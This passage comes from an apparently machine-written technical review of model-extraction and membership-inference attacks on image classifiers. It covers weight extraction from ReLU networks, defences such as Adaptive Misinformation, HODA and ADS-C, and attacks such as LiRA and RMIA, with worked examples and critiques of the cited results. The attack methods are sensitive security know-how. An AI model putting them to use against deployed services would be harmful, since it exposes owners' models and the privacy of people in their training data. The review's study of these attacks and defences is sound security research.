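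The attacker uses further queries to determine the sign. They repeat this for every unit in the first layer, mathematically strip that layer away and start on the next. They recover the last layer by solving a set of linear equations. Creases occur throughout the input space, so an attacker can recover a digit classifier without sending it any digits.

Earlier versions of the attack required the attacker to know the architecture. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed this requirement for fully connected ReLU networks. They guess the width of a layer, starting at one unit and adding one at a time. In one version of their attack, a guess that is too large produces weights of zero for the units that don't exist. The faster version recovered an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 units in 44 minutes,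 and the slower one took two and a half hours.

In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did the same for small convolutional networks. A convolutional unit responds only to a small patch of the image, so the pattern of zeros among its recovered weights shows the size of the patch. For one network with two convolutional layers, the whole attack took about 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes. They also recovered the architectures of their test networks when the victim returned only hard labels.

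The fast attacks need favourable conditions. Shen and colleagues assume access to the raw scores, and they test a guess by checking whether certain quantities fall to around 10⁻¹². A service that rounded its probabilities to two decimal places would hide most creases, including every crease in a region where its confidence rounded to 1.00 throughout.

Attackers cannot yet rebuild larger networks accurately, at least with hard labels. Biswas and colleagues tried to rebuild networks from recovered weights and predicted labels. On the two smallest artificial victims, the rebuilt networks agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of test inputs. On two CIFAR-10 victims, agreement was only 56.4% and 58.3%, even though parts of the attack had access to the victim's gradients, hidden activations and true weights. Earlier attackers without such access had matched more of a CIFAR-10 victim's answers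 by training a copy on 10,000 unrelated photographs.

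## Detecting unfamiliar queries and answering them falsely

Attackers who want to copy a model but lack its training data have to query it with other data. The model's owner can try to detect these unfamiliar queries and refuse them, or answer them falsely so that the attacker trains on wrong labels. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) built a defence on this idea in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*. Shafran and colleagues' modified victim model works in much the same way.

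### Adaptive Misinformation

Kariyappa and Qureshi noticed that a CIFAR-10 classifier was usually less confident on attackers' queries than on ordinary test images. To widen that gap, the owner first trains the classifier with outlier exposure, so that it splits its probability evenly on a set of unrelated images. The owner also trains a second network to be wrong. If r(y | x) is the probability that this network gives to the correct class y, its training minimises

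average over training examples (x, y) of −ln(1 − r(y | x))

which is lowest when the correct class gets no probability at all.

When a query arrives, the service computes the first classifier's confidence c and compares it with a threshold τ. It then returns a blend of the true probabilities p(k) and the false ones r(k):

p′(k) = (1 − α) × p(k) + α × r(k), where α = 1 / (1 + exp(1000 × (c − τ)))

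Suppose τ is 0.80. The cat photograph in the first section's three-class example had a confidence of 0.844, so the exponent is 44, α is below 10⁻¹⁹, and the user gets the true answer. If an unfamiliar picture gets 0.60 for dog, 0.30 for cat and 0.10 for horse, the exponent is −200, α is practically 1, and the service returns the second network's answer, which might be 0.90 for horse. The formula works almost like a switch, because the two answers mix noticeably only when confidence is within about 0.005 of the threshold.

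The most striking result is for Flowers-17, a set of photographs of 17 kinds of flower. The attacker sent 50,000 ImageNet photographs, as in Knockoff Nets. When the threshold was set so that the victim was 91.1% accurate, the copy was 14.3% accurate, compared with about 6% for guessing. Prediction poisoning, an earlier defence by Orekondy and colleagues, left the copy 63.6% accurate at about the same victim accuracy.

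Prediction poisoning mixes every answer with a distribution chosen to push the copy's training as far as possible in the wrong direction. Honest users get the distorted answers too, and the copy can still learn from them because they stay correlated with the true ones. On MNIST and Flowers-17, Kariyappa and Qureshi found that copies stayed close to 50% accurate even when the distortion reduced the victim's own accuracy to zero.

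Adaptive Misinformation also reduces accuracy for honest users. The undefended flower classifier was 98.2% accurate, so in the setting that produced the 14.3% result, honest users lost about seven correct answers in every hundred. Kariyappa and Qureshi also report reducing copies' accuracy by up to 40% while reducing the victim's by less than 0.5%, but those figures must describe other settings.

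The defence harms users with unusual but legitimate images, such as a badly lit flower or a rare variety. It gives them an answer from a network trained to be wrong, instead of an uncertain answer that might well have been right. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest adjusting the two networks' confidence so that an attacker can't tell true answers from false ones, but honest users wouldn't be able to tell either.

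### When the classifier is too confident

The defence acts only when confidence is low. In the three-class example, the classifier gave the house number a confidence of 0.909, so an attacker who sent it would get the true answer if the threshold were 0.80. Raising the threshold to 0.92 would catch the house number, but it would also give a false answer to the person with the cat. An overconfident classifier therefore gives its real answers to the queries that the owner most wants to answer falsely.

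Atli and colleagues tested how many of an attacker's ImageNet queries could be detected from the classifier's confidence alone, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of honest users' images. This method caught 77% of the queries to a traffic-sign classifier but only 5% of those to a classifier of diabetic eye disease, the same as flagging queries at random. Orekondy and colleagues' eye-disease classifier was overconfident, which made it harder for the attacker to choose queries. Overconfidence like this would also leave the owner unable to recognise the attacker's queries.

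These victims were trained without outlier exposure, which Adaptive Misinformation relies on. But outlier exposure works best when the owner's unrelated images resemble the attacker's queries, and in Tang and colleagues' tests, models trained with it were still highly confident on photographs of unknown objects. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *D-ADD* that some attackers also generate queries that maximise the victim's confidence. A confidence threshold would presumably let most of those through.

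### A separate detector

Atli and colleagues avoided this dependence by training a separate detector that uses the image, not the victim's output, as its input. They took a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, froze its features and trained a simple two-class model on them to separate the victim's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. The attacker's queries were 10,000 other ImageNet photographs.

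| Victim's task | Attack queries caught | Honest images flagged | Caught by plain confidence, flagging 5% of honest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | 99% | 1% | 5% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 4% | 33% |
| Birds | 93% | 7% | 39% |
| 256 kinds of object | 63% | 44% | 13% |

The detector works very well for specialised tasks and badly for general ones. The attacker sends everyday pictures like those in ImageNet, which are easy to tell apart from retina scans. But the object classifier's honest users send everyday pictures too. Refusing 44% of theirs would make the service useless, and Atli and colleagues say this detector is not fit for deployment.

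If 1% of the queries to the bird classifier came from an attacker, the detector would flag more than seven legitimate queries for every attack query it caught.

The tests may also overstate the detector's accuracy, since the honest users' images came from the same dataset as the victim's training images. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide and had to be enlarged for the network, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise the resulting blur. If so, it could flag an honest user's sharp photograph of a cat.

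In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) object that Atli and colleagues trained their detector on images from the attacker's own source, which a real owner would not know. Atli and colleagues had partly answered this by testing the detector on 20,000 photographs from another collection, OpenImages, with almost the same results. But OpenImages is also a broad collection of ordinary photographs, so the test doesn't show how the detector would handle noise or generated images.

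### Judging accounts by the difficulty of their queries

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' own method, HODA, evaluates whole accounts. The owner saves copies of the classifier at intervals during training. Every saved copy labels each incoming query, and the query's difficulty is the number of the first copy after which the label never changes. With five copies numbered 0 to 4, the labels dog, cat, cat, cat, cat give a difficulty of 1, and the labels dog, cat, deer, cat, deer give a difficulty of 4. The method needs neither the correct label nor the classifier's confidence.

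Most CIFAR-10 test images are easy for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but few attack queries are. HODA counts an account's queries at each difficulty level and measures the distance from the usual pattern as one minus the correlation between the two. As an invented example, suppose the usual shares at the five levels are 0.70, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05, and an account's shares are 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20. The correlation is 0.911, so the distance is 0.089. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with five saved copies and 100 queries per account, the limit was 0.044, so HODA would flag this account.

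With 11 saved copies and 100 queries per account, HODA detected every simulated attacker in four kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers. An attacker's copy trained on 100 answers reached 17.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.9% when the attacker was never stopped. The defence takes a lot of computation because the service has to classify each query 11 times.

HODA's false-alarm rate was 0.02% when honest users sent images from the CIFAR-10 test set. It rose to 5.27% when the simulated honest users sent photographs from STL-10, a dataset that shares nine of CIFAR-10's classes but comes from a different source. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues say that a looser limit would bring this rate close to zero with almost no loss in detection, but an owner would need to know how honest users' images differ before choosing that limit.

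When the same simulated users queried the CIFAR-100 classifier, HODA flagged all of them. The researchers count this as a success because they treat anyone who sends out-of-distribution images as an attacker. HODA could not distinguish such an attacker from a customer who had misunderstood what the service was for.

Mei and colleagues also judge accounts, because an honest user's image can look more unusual than an attacker's, which makes detectors that judge one query at a time raise too many false alarms. Their method first corrects for a general shift in an honest user's images, then compares the features of an account's recent queries with those of each class's training images. It still assumes that honest users' queries are, on the whole, closer to the training data than attackers' queries are. The method returns random labels to accounts it flags, so wrongly flagging an account can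 spoil a series of answers for that customer.

### Answering "none of these"

A service can also report that an input is unfamiliar. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, added an extra class for invalid inputs and trained the classifier on images altered to cause mistakes. The more an image had been altered, the more probability the classifier was trained to give to the extra class. For example, if changing 5% of the pixels fooled the classifier on 60% of validation images, the target probability for the extra class was 0.6 for an image with 5% of its pixels changed.

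An attacker who built a copy by sending altered images got "none" for most of them and learned little about the boundaries between the real classes. But the copy was slightly better when the attacker kept the "none" answers as an extra class instead of discarding them.

Accuracy barely changed for honest users. On clean images, it fell from 97.77% to 97.37% for traffic signs and rose from 99.35% to 99.46% for handwritten digits. A clean image labelled "none" counts as an error, so the classifier rejected at most 2.63% of the traffic signs and 0.54% of the digits.

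The experiment used altered images from the victim's task, so it is weak evidence about unrelated photographs. A classifier that learns to reject altered road signs may still label a picture of a dog as a road sign. Similarly, training on noise did not lower confidence on unknown objects.

The main advantage of answering "none" is that a wrongly rejected user knows there is a problem. Hosseini and colleagues argue that rejection often does little harm, because a patient might have another test or a driver might take over from the car. A false answer could lead to the patient getting the wrong treatment. Atli and colleagues warn that deliberately false answers may be unacceptable in some uses, such as detecting malicious software.

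### Copiers whose queries look familiar

None of these detectors can reliably catch an attacker whose queries come from the same distribution as those of honest users. Atli and colleagues concede this about their own detector and conclude that a strong but realistic attacker could copy a classifier almost undetectably. Mei and colleagues reply that someone with enough in-distribution data could train a comparable model without stealing one. But such an attacker may have images without labels, which are expensive to get for medical scans.

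In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that it is becoming less reliable to assume attackers' queries will be unfamiliar to a model, because modern models learn from broad public data that attackers can also collect. They propose training replacement models that agree with the original on its training data but are hard for a simulated copier to learn from. The simulated copier's queries are cropped, distorted and recoloured training images. Honest users' pictures vary in these ways too, so making the answers to such images harder to learn from could also make the answers less accurate.

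*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) still assumes that attack queries are probably out-of-distribution. Its defense protects models that classify data arranged as networks, and it trains on a separate set of out-of-distribution data.

Spreading queries across accounts doesn't help an attacker evade Adaptive Misinformation or Atli and colleagues' detector, because both treat every query separately. It weakens methods that judge accounts. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need about 500 accounts to send 50,000 queries with no more than 100 from each. They consider this a serious extra burden, but it might not deter a well-funded attacker. In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) cite Anthropic's report of an attempt to copy its language model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At 100 queries each, that many accounts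 could send 2.4 million queries.

Image generators make detection harder. DiMEx, an attack by Thesia and Suthar, uses Stable Diffusion to search for informative queries. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell only from 84.9% to 61.2% against PRADA, a detector that flags unusual distances between an account's queries, and to 68.2% against a filter based on nearest neighbours. Thesia and Suthar conclude that realistic generated images make traditional OOD defences obsolete.

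PRADA compares an account's queries with one another rather than with the training data. DiMEx searches for images on which the victim model's predictions are uncertain, so the model should classify its best queries with low confidence. A confidence threshold might catch many of them, but Thesia and Suthar didn't test one.

Their own defence compares the main classifier's label with those of smaller models trained on parts of the data, and checks whether an account's successive queries move in a steady direction. If h(t) is the victim's internal features for query t, each step is h(t) − h(t − 1), and the score is the average cosine of the angle between successive steps. An attacker who is gradually improving an image should keep moving in roughly the same direction, which gives a positive score.

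Together, the two checks cut the attack's success rate to 21.6% and lowered accuracy for honest users by 1.4 percentage points. Thesia and Suthar tested them on one dataset, against their own attack, and didn't report how often the direction check flags honest accounts. They expect independent queries to score about zero, but the expected value is closer to −0.5, because a step out to an unusual image is usually followed by a step back. Honest users' images also aren't always independent, and someone who uploads successive frames of a video could produce a steady drift and be flagged.

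### Changing the probabilities but not the label

Ullah and Khojasteh consider an attacker who has unlabelled images from the victim's own distribution. Instead of detecting unfamiliar queries, the service distorts its answers to all users without ever changing the top class.

The owner trains a small network to stand in for the attacker's copy and uses it to estimate, for each query, Δ(k), which is how much worse the copy would perform if it learned to give class k more probability. The service multiplies the probability of each class k by exp(λΔ(k)), where λ sets the strength of the distortion, and rescales the results to sum to one.

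Without further changes, this works badly because the classifiers are overconfident. On half the CIFAR-10 test images, the victim's confidence was above 0.99999. If a wrong class has a probability of 10⁻⁷, multiplying it by 100 gives only 10⁻⁵, which hardly affects the attacker's copy. A stronger distortion starts to change the top class on images where its lead was small. On CIFAR-100, a strength of 0.5 lowered the copy's accuracy by 5.9 percentage points and the victim's by 12.2.

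ADS-C therefore sets a separate limit on λ for each query. Suppose the top class leads its closest rival by 5 in raw score, and each unit of λ reduces that lead by 10. The top class would change at λ = 0.5. ADS-C keeps a lead of at least 0.05, so it stops at λ = (5 − 0.05) / 10 = 0.495.

The next table gives the accuracy of the copies at the strongest setting tested. The victim's accuracy didn't change.

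| Task | Soft labels, no defence | Soft labels, ADS-C | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | 51.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.3% | 30.0% | 47.0% |

The last column shows that much of the benefit disappears when an attacker ignores the probabilities and trains on the labels. The copy is then as good as one trained on soft labels from the undefended service. An owner could get the same protection by returning only the label. When Ullah and Khojasteh lifted the limit for a random tenth of the CIFAR-100 images, so that some labels became wrong, the hard-label copy fell to 38.5%, but the victim also lost 6.4 percentage points.

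Ullah and Khojasteh say the defence does no harm at all to honest users, which is true only for users who read only the label. They acknowledge that it harms applications that use the full probabilities. In the example above, if there were only two classes, the defence would lower the reported confidence from 0.993 to 0.512. A doctor who used the confidence to decide which scans to check again could no longer rely on it.

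Overconfidence also explains why hard labels worked so well here. When nearly all the probability is on one class, the soft label adds little to the hard one. Using a temperature of 4 to lower the CIFAR-100 victim's confidence, with no other defence, made the copy 4.7 percentage points more accurate because it exposed similarities between classes. The same change made the CIFAR-10 copy one point less accurate.

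All of these queries were familiar images. In Shafran and colleagues' study, soft labels helped far more when the attacker had few training images and relied on random pixels. ADS-C might therefore do more harm to a copier who depends on unfamiliar queries, but Ullah and Khojasteh did not test such a copier.

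## Whether confidence reveals which examples were in the training data

An attacker can use the same probabilities that help copy a classifier to identify its training examples when the classifier is more confident on those examples than on similar ones it has never seen. If its confidence is equally high on every input, it doesn't help the attacker tell them apart. Researchers disagree about whether overconfidence protects or exposes training data, largely because they compare confidence on different sets of inputs.

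### Treating high confidence as a sign of membership

Researchers call the training examples members and all other inputs non-members. Training raises the probability that a classifier gives to the right class of each member, so members tend to get higher confidence than non-members. An attacker can therefore guess that an input is a member if the classifier's confidence on it exceeds a threshold. The attacker doesn't know which inputs are members, so they choose the threshold using a stand-in classifier, called a shadow model, which they train on similar data. They know which examples the shadow model was trained on, so they can find the confidence level that best separates those examples from others.

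Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, tested three attacks of this kind. The first uses the largest predicted probability, the second uses the entropy of all the probabilities, and the third feeds the three largest probabilities to a small network. The target classifiers were trained on 12,500 CIFAR-10 images or on 8,232 photographs from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. The attacker knew the target's architecture and training procedure, and trained one shadow model on separate images from the same source.

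Against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the top-confidence attack flagged 92.3% of members as members, but also 44.8% of non-members. Its AUROC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, was 0.775. The model's average confidence was 1.0000, to four decimal places, on the non-members that the attack flagged and 0.887 on the rest. The attack's threshold must therefore have been extremely close to 1, and many non-members still exceeded it.

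### The argument that overconfidence protects training data

Hintersdorf and colleagues attribute these false alarms to overconfidence. They prove that an attacker who relies on top confidence or entropy will mistake almost any non-member for a member if the input is multiplied by a large enough number. The proof builds on the theorem that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray, so it eventually exceeds any threshold below 1. Entropy tends to zero at the same time, so an entropy threshold fails too. The proof doesn't cover the attack that uses a small network, because that network could label near-certain predictions as either members or non-members.

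In the experiment, multiplying the normalised CIFAR-10 test images by 255 made the top-confidence attack flag 99.8% of them as members. The attack flagged 91.0% with EfficientNetB0, which the theorem doesn't cover because its activation function isn't piecewise linear. These inputs lie far outside the range of valid images, so these rates are weak evidence of how the attack treats ordinary candidates. The next table gives the share of valid or nearly natural non-members that the same attack flagged.

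| Non-members | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| Generated images of CIFAR-10 classes | 51.6% | 55.8% |
| Photographs of cats | 44.9% | 52.4% |
| STL-10 photographs | 32.7% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 14.8% | 19.0% |
| House numbers | 6.3% | 20.8% |
| Test images with shuffled pixels | 58.4% | 19.2% |

The attack made most of its mistakes on images that show the classifier's own classes, including cats and STL-10 photographs. It flagged house numbers much less often than CIFAR-10 test images. Confidence is usually lower on unfamiliar photographs, so an attacker can rule most of them out by looking for very high confidence. Images with shuffled pixels are an exception for the ResNet, and the attack gave false alarms on 87.4% of them with a smaller convolutional network.

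Hintersdorf and colleagues also point out that an image generator can supply an unlimited number of false positives. Any attack that sometimes makes mistakes will make unlimited mistakes if given unlimited candidates, so the false-positive rate matters more. At about 50%, it is a serious problem for this attack.

### What label smoothing does to the leak

If overconfidence makes training examples harder to identify, reducing it should make them easier to identify. Hintersdorf and colleagues tested this with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the right class from 1 to 1 − α + α/K and raises the target for each other class from 0 to α/K, where K is the number of classes and α is the smoothing strength. For 120 dog breeds and α = 0.1, these targets are 0.901 and 0.0008.

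The table compares five versions of a ResNet-50 trained on Stanford Dogs. The Laplace approximation averages over plausible weights in the last layer.

| Version | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Attack AUROC, top confidence | Attack AUROC, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.7% | 0.251 | 0.781 | 0.783 |
| Label smoothing | 64.7% | 0.058 | 0.856 | 0.862 |
| Laplace approximation | 59.6% | 0.056 | 0.782 | 0.784 |
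| Temperature of 10 | 59.7% | 0.510 | 0.698 | 0.796 |
| Weight decay | 48.2% | 0.119 | 0.618 | 0.619 |

Label smoothing cut the calibration error by more than three-quarters and made members considerably easier to identify. On the CIFAR-10 network, it also reduced the calibration error, from 0.240 to 0.133, and raised the AUROC from 0.775 to 0.871. Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between calibration and privacy.

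Their other results don't support such a general rule. The Laplace approximation improved calibration slightly more than label smoothing did but left the attack's AUROC almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the calibration error to 0.087 and the AUROC to 0.753. On Stanford Dogs, weight decay halved the calibration error. It also made the attack much weaker but lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. Hintersdorf and colleagues nevertheless describe weight decay as a defence that conflicts with calibration.

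Label smoothing seems to have increased the leak because it lowered confidence more on unseen photographs than on training photographs. The reported averages imply that confidence on unseen dogs fell from about 0.85 to 0.59. The target confidence for the training photographs was still 0.90, and the network classified 99.6% of them correctly.

Dividing every score by a temperature of 10 made the network's confidence far too low, which accounts for the calibration error of 0.510. It weakened the attack that used only the top confidence but not the one that used the top three probabilities, because the scores still differed from one another.

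The victim models were also heavily overfitted. The ordinary dog classifier was 98.5% accurate on its training photographs and 59.7% on new ones, and the CIFAR-10 ResNet was 100% accurate on its training images and 69.4% on new ones. Each figure comes from a single run. Hintersdorf and colleagues mention that label smoothing sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the dog classifier's false alarms on shuffled pixels, so at least some of the results vary from run to run.

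### The argument that overconfidence exposes training data

Chen and Pattabiraman argue in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2024) that overconfidence on training examples is the common cause of membership leaks. On Purchase100, the shopping records that Shokri and colleagues also used, an ordinary network's average confidence was more than 25 percentage points higher on training records than on test records. An attacker could identify 14.4% of members while misidentifying only 0.1% of non-members as members.

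Their defence, HAMP, lowers confidence in three ways. It gives each training example a much softer target than label smoothing usually does. If t is the target, its entropy must be at least γ × ln K, where γ is a setting between 0.5 and 0.99. With ten classes and γ = 0.9, the right class gets about 0.35 and each of the others about 0.07. HAMP also rewards the network for spreading its probabilities. If H is the entropy of the network's output p, the loss is

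average over training examples of [sum over k of t(k) × ln(t(k) / p(k))] − α × average of H

where α sets the strength of the reward.

Once the classifier is in use, HAMP replaces the probabilities in every answer. For each query, it also classifies a random input and assigns that input's probabilities to the classes in the order of the real answer. Suppose a cat photograph gets 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for horse, and the random input's probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The user receives 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for horse. The ranking of the classes stays the same, but the probabilities no longer depend on whether the photograph was in the training set.

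Chen and Pattabiraman tried nine attacks on classifiers for five datasets. For the strongest attack in each case, the average share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, while average accuracy fell by only 0.46 percentage points. On Purchase100, the share fell from 14.4% to 4.8% with the softer targets alone, 3.4% with the entropy reward alone, 8.5% with the replaced probabilities alone and 0.4% with all three.

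The 8.5% shows that hiding the original probabilities isn't enough, because the predicted labels also leak information about membership. A training example tends to lie farther from a decision boundary than a new one, so changing its label takes a larger change to the input. On an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier, an attacker needed an average change of 0.342 to alter the label of a training image and 0.226 for a test image. With HAMP, the figures were 0.289 and 0.234.

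HAMP protects members by making the classifier very underconfident. On Purchase100, the average entropy of its predictions was 4.485 on members and 4.490 on non-members, compared with 0.389 and 0.576 for the ordinary network. If these entropies use natural logarithms, an even split across 100 classes has an entropy of 4.605. An entropy of 4.49 would mean a confidence of about 0.09 if the other classes shared the remaining probability equally, yet the classifier was right 81% of the time. The probabilities that HAMP substitutes for these are no more useful for judging how likely an answer is to be correct. Chen and Pattabiraman acknowledge that this may make the scores less useful, and that HAMP has no formal privacy guarantee.

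They expect random inputs to receive low confidence, which is often false for ordinary image classifiers. Shafran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 victim model gave most random inputs more than 90% confidence. But the replacement step would hide membership just as well with high confidence scores, because the scores come from an unrelated input.

Chen and Pattabiraman's results for label smoothing are mixed. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, label smoothing raised the share of members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 3.9% to 5.6%. On Purchase100 it must have lowered the share, because the average over three datasets, including these two, was only 5.1%.

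### Two different gaps

Hintersdorf and colleagues focus mainly on high confidence across all inputs, which makes training examples (members) hard to distinguish from non-members because both get near-certain predictions. Chen and Pattabiraman focus on how much more confident a classifier is on members than on non-members. A classifier that is overconfident on both can still leak membership if that difference is large enough.

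The usual calibration error can't measure the difference in confidence between members (examples in the training data) and non-members, because researchers compute it on test examples, which are all non-members. With label smoothing and with the Laplace approximation, the dog classifier had almost the same calibration error but leaked quite different amounts of information about membership. A defender could narrow the gap by raising confidence on non-members or lowering it on members, but either change could make calibration worse.

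A theoretical paper that seems to settle the dispute in favour of calibration actually defines it in terms of members. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, derive upper limits on an attacker's advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The limits rise with the relative calibration error

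Δ = (average confidence in the right class after training on the example − true probability) / true probability

The model also assumes that networks trained without the example give the right class its true probability on average. Δ is therefore the relative gap in average probability between members and non-members. If networks give the right class an average probability of 0.60 when trained without the example and 0.90 when trained with it, Δ is 0.5. The result makes sense for that gap, but it doesn't show that a network would leak more if its confidence were equally inflated on members and non-members.

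The limits also fall when the right answer is uncertain or when the network's answers vary a lot with its training data. Both conditions tend to lower confidence and make training examples harder to distinguish from other inputs.

### Why average accuracy can mislead

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first is useful to an attacker, who needs to be right about the people they expose, even if there are only a few.

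Carlini and colleagues tested an attack that classifies examples with low loss as members of the training data. On a CIFAR-10 network, it was right about 60% of the time, but it could not confidently identify members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, which is slightly worse than guessing. The attack was good at ruling images out, since all the images in the 1% with the highest loss were non-members.

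They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) calls this the standard way to quantify a model's privacy risk and connects it to the EU's data-protection rules on singling people out.

The share of candidates who are really members also matters. If that share is π, the chance that an accusation is correct is

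precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose 1% of an attacker's candidates are members. With the rates of Hintersdorf and colleagues' top-confidence attack on CIFAR-10, 92.3% and 44.8%, only 2% of the accusations would be correct. An attack that found just 8.4% of members but had a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be right 46% of the time.

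### Comparing each example with other models

A single confidence threshold fails because some examples are easy to classify whether or not the classifier was trained on them. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that most attacks without a separate threshold for each example can't reliably distinguish easy non-members from hard members. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, addresses this by measuring how other models respond to the same example.

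The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the candidate in their training data and half without it. Each model gives some probability p to the candidate's right class, which the attacker converts to a score:

φ = ln(p / (1 − p))

This spreads out probabilities near 1, so that 0.9999 becomes 9.2 and 0.99999 becomes 11.5. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores of the models trained with the candidate and another to the scores of those trained without it. They then compute the victim model's score for the candidate and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. A large ratio suggests that the candidate was in the victim's training data.

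In an invented example, the two curves for an easy photograph have averages of 7 with the photograph in training and 6 without it, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The victim gives the right class a probability of 0.9975, which is a score of 6. The ratio is 0.61, weak evidence that the photograph was not in training. For a difficult photograph with the same standard deviations, the averages are 4 and −1. The victim's probability is 0.95, a score of 2.94, and the ratio is about 1,370, strong evidence that the photograph was in training. If both judgements are correct, a fixed confidence threshold of 0.99 would get both photographs wrong, because it would label the easy one a member and the difficult one a non-member.

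LiRA can therefore still work when confidence is high, as long as models trained without the example are similarly confident. It does need confidence scores with enough digits, because rounding would hide the differences between probabilities close to 1.

On a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy, LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the loss-based attack identified practically none. Their average accuracies were much closer, at 63.8% and 59.4%. On CIFAR-100, LiRA found 27.6% of members. These tests used 256 shadow models. In a version that needs less compute, the attacker trains only models that exclude the candidate example and checks whether the victim model's score is unusually high compared with theirs.

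Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, reduce the number of models needed by also comparing the candidate with other examples. In their attack, RMIA, each example x gets the ratio

R(x) = victim's probability for the right class of x / average probability from reference models

The candidate's score is the share of comparison examples z for which R(x) / R(z) is at least γ, a threshold of 1 or more. Suppose the victim gives a difficult image a confidence of 0.95 and the reference models average 0.40, so its ratio R(x) is about 2.38. If most comparison images have ratios near 1 and γ is 2, the image meets the threshold in most comparisons. An easy image that gets 0.999 from the victim and 0.998 from the reference models has a ratio of about 1 and meets the threshold in hardly any.

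With one reference model, RMIA had an AUROC of 0.686 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.532 for LiRA. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, RMIA found 1.2% of members and LiRA found 0.5%. With 254 reference models, half of them trained on the candidate example, the AUROCs were almost equal (0.723 for RMIA and 0.720 for LiRA), but RMIA still found more members at the same false-positive rate, 4.3% compared with 3.4%.

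### When false alarms on unfamiliar inputs matter

An insurer who wants to know whether a hospital trained a model on a particular patient's record already has a plausible record to test, so false alarms on house numbers or shuffled pixels don't affect it. The insurer would be misled if the attack also flagged records of patients who weren't in the training data. In Hintersdorf and colleagues' experiments, mistakes of this kind were already common enough to make the simple attack unreliable.

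Out-of-distribution inputs matter more when an attacker has no specific example to test. To reconstruct training data, the attacker might generate an enormous number of possible examples and use membership inference to pick out the real ones. Zarifzadeh and colleagues point out that most of these candidates are out-of-distribution non-members, so false positives could far outnumber the few real members even at a very low false-positive rate.

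False alarms also matter if a data owner uses membership inference to prove that a company trained on their data without permission. Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that evidence for a court would have to be reliable across many kinds of data. They also suggest that someone could hide members among a larger number of altered images that the classifier labels with near certainty.

Discarding low-confidence inputs only partly helps an attacker identify members. Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, using images from CINIC-10 as the non-members. A plain confidence threshold had a high AUROC because these images usually got lower confidence than the members. But it found few members at low false-positive rates, and a stricter threshold would also discard members that are hard to classify. RMIA's AUROC was at least 21% higher than that of an older attack that uses reference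 models, while the version of LiRA that needs less computation did little better than guessing.

CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, so each of its images has a correct label. For an input from no known class, the attacker would have to choose one. If they used the victim model's prediction, reference models might be just as confident in a different class, and the input could then look like a member of the training set. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also tried pure noise and found that RMIA's advantage over the other attacks was even larger. That is encouraging for the attacker, but the test doesn't cover photographs of unknown objects.

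### How training affects the leak

Recent work supports reducing confidence on training examples, but mainly through ordinary methods for preventing overfitting. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) repeated LiRA's tests with 256 shadow models and varied the victim model's training. They added more varied changes to the training images, dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) and stronger weight decay. They also tried starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

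The next table gives the best result from any version of LiRA, with the threshold set under conditions that favour the attacker. The loss ratio is the average loss on test images divided by the average loss on training images.

| Dataset | Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | As in the original tests | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 3.5% |
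| CIFAR-10 | Less overfitting, pretrained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.8% |
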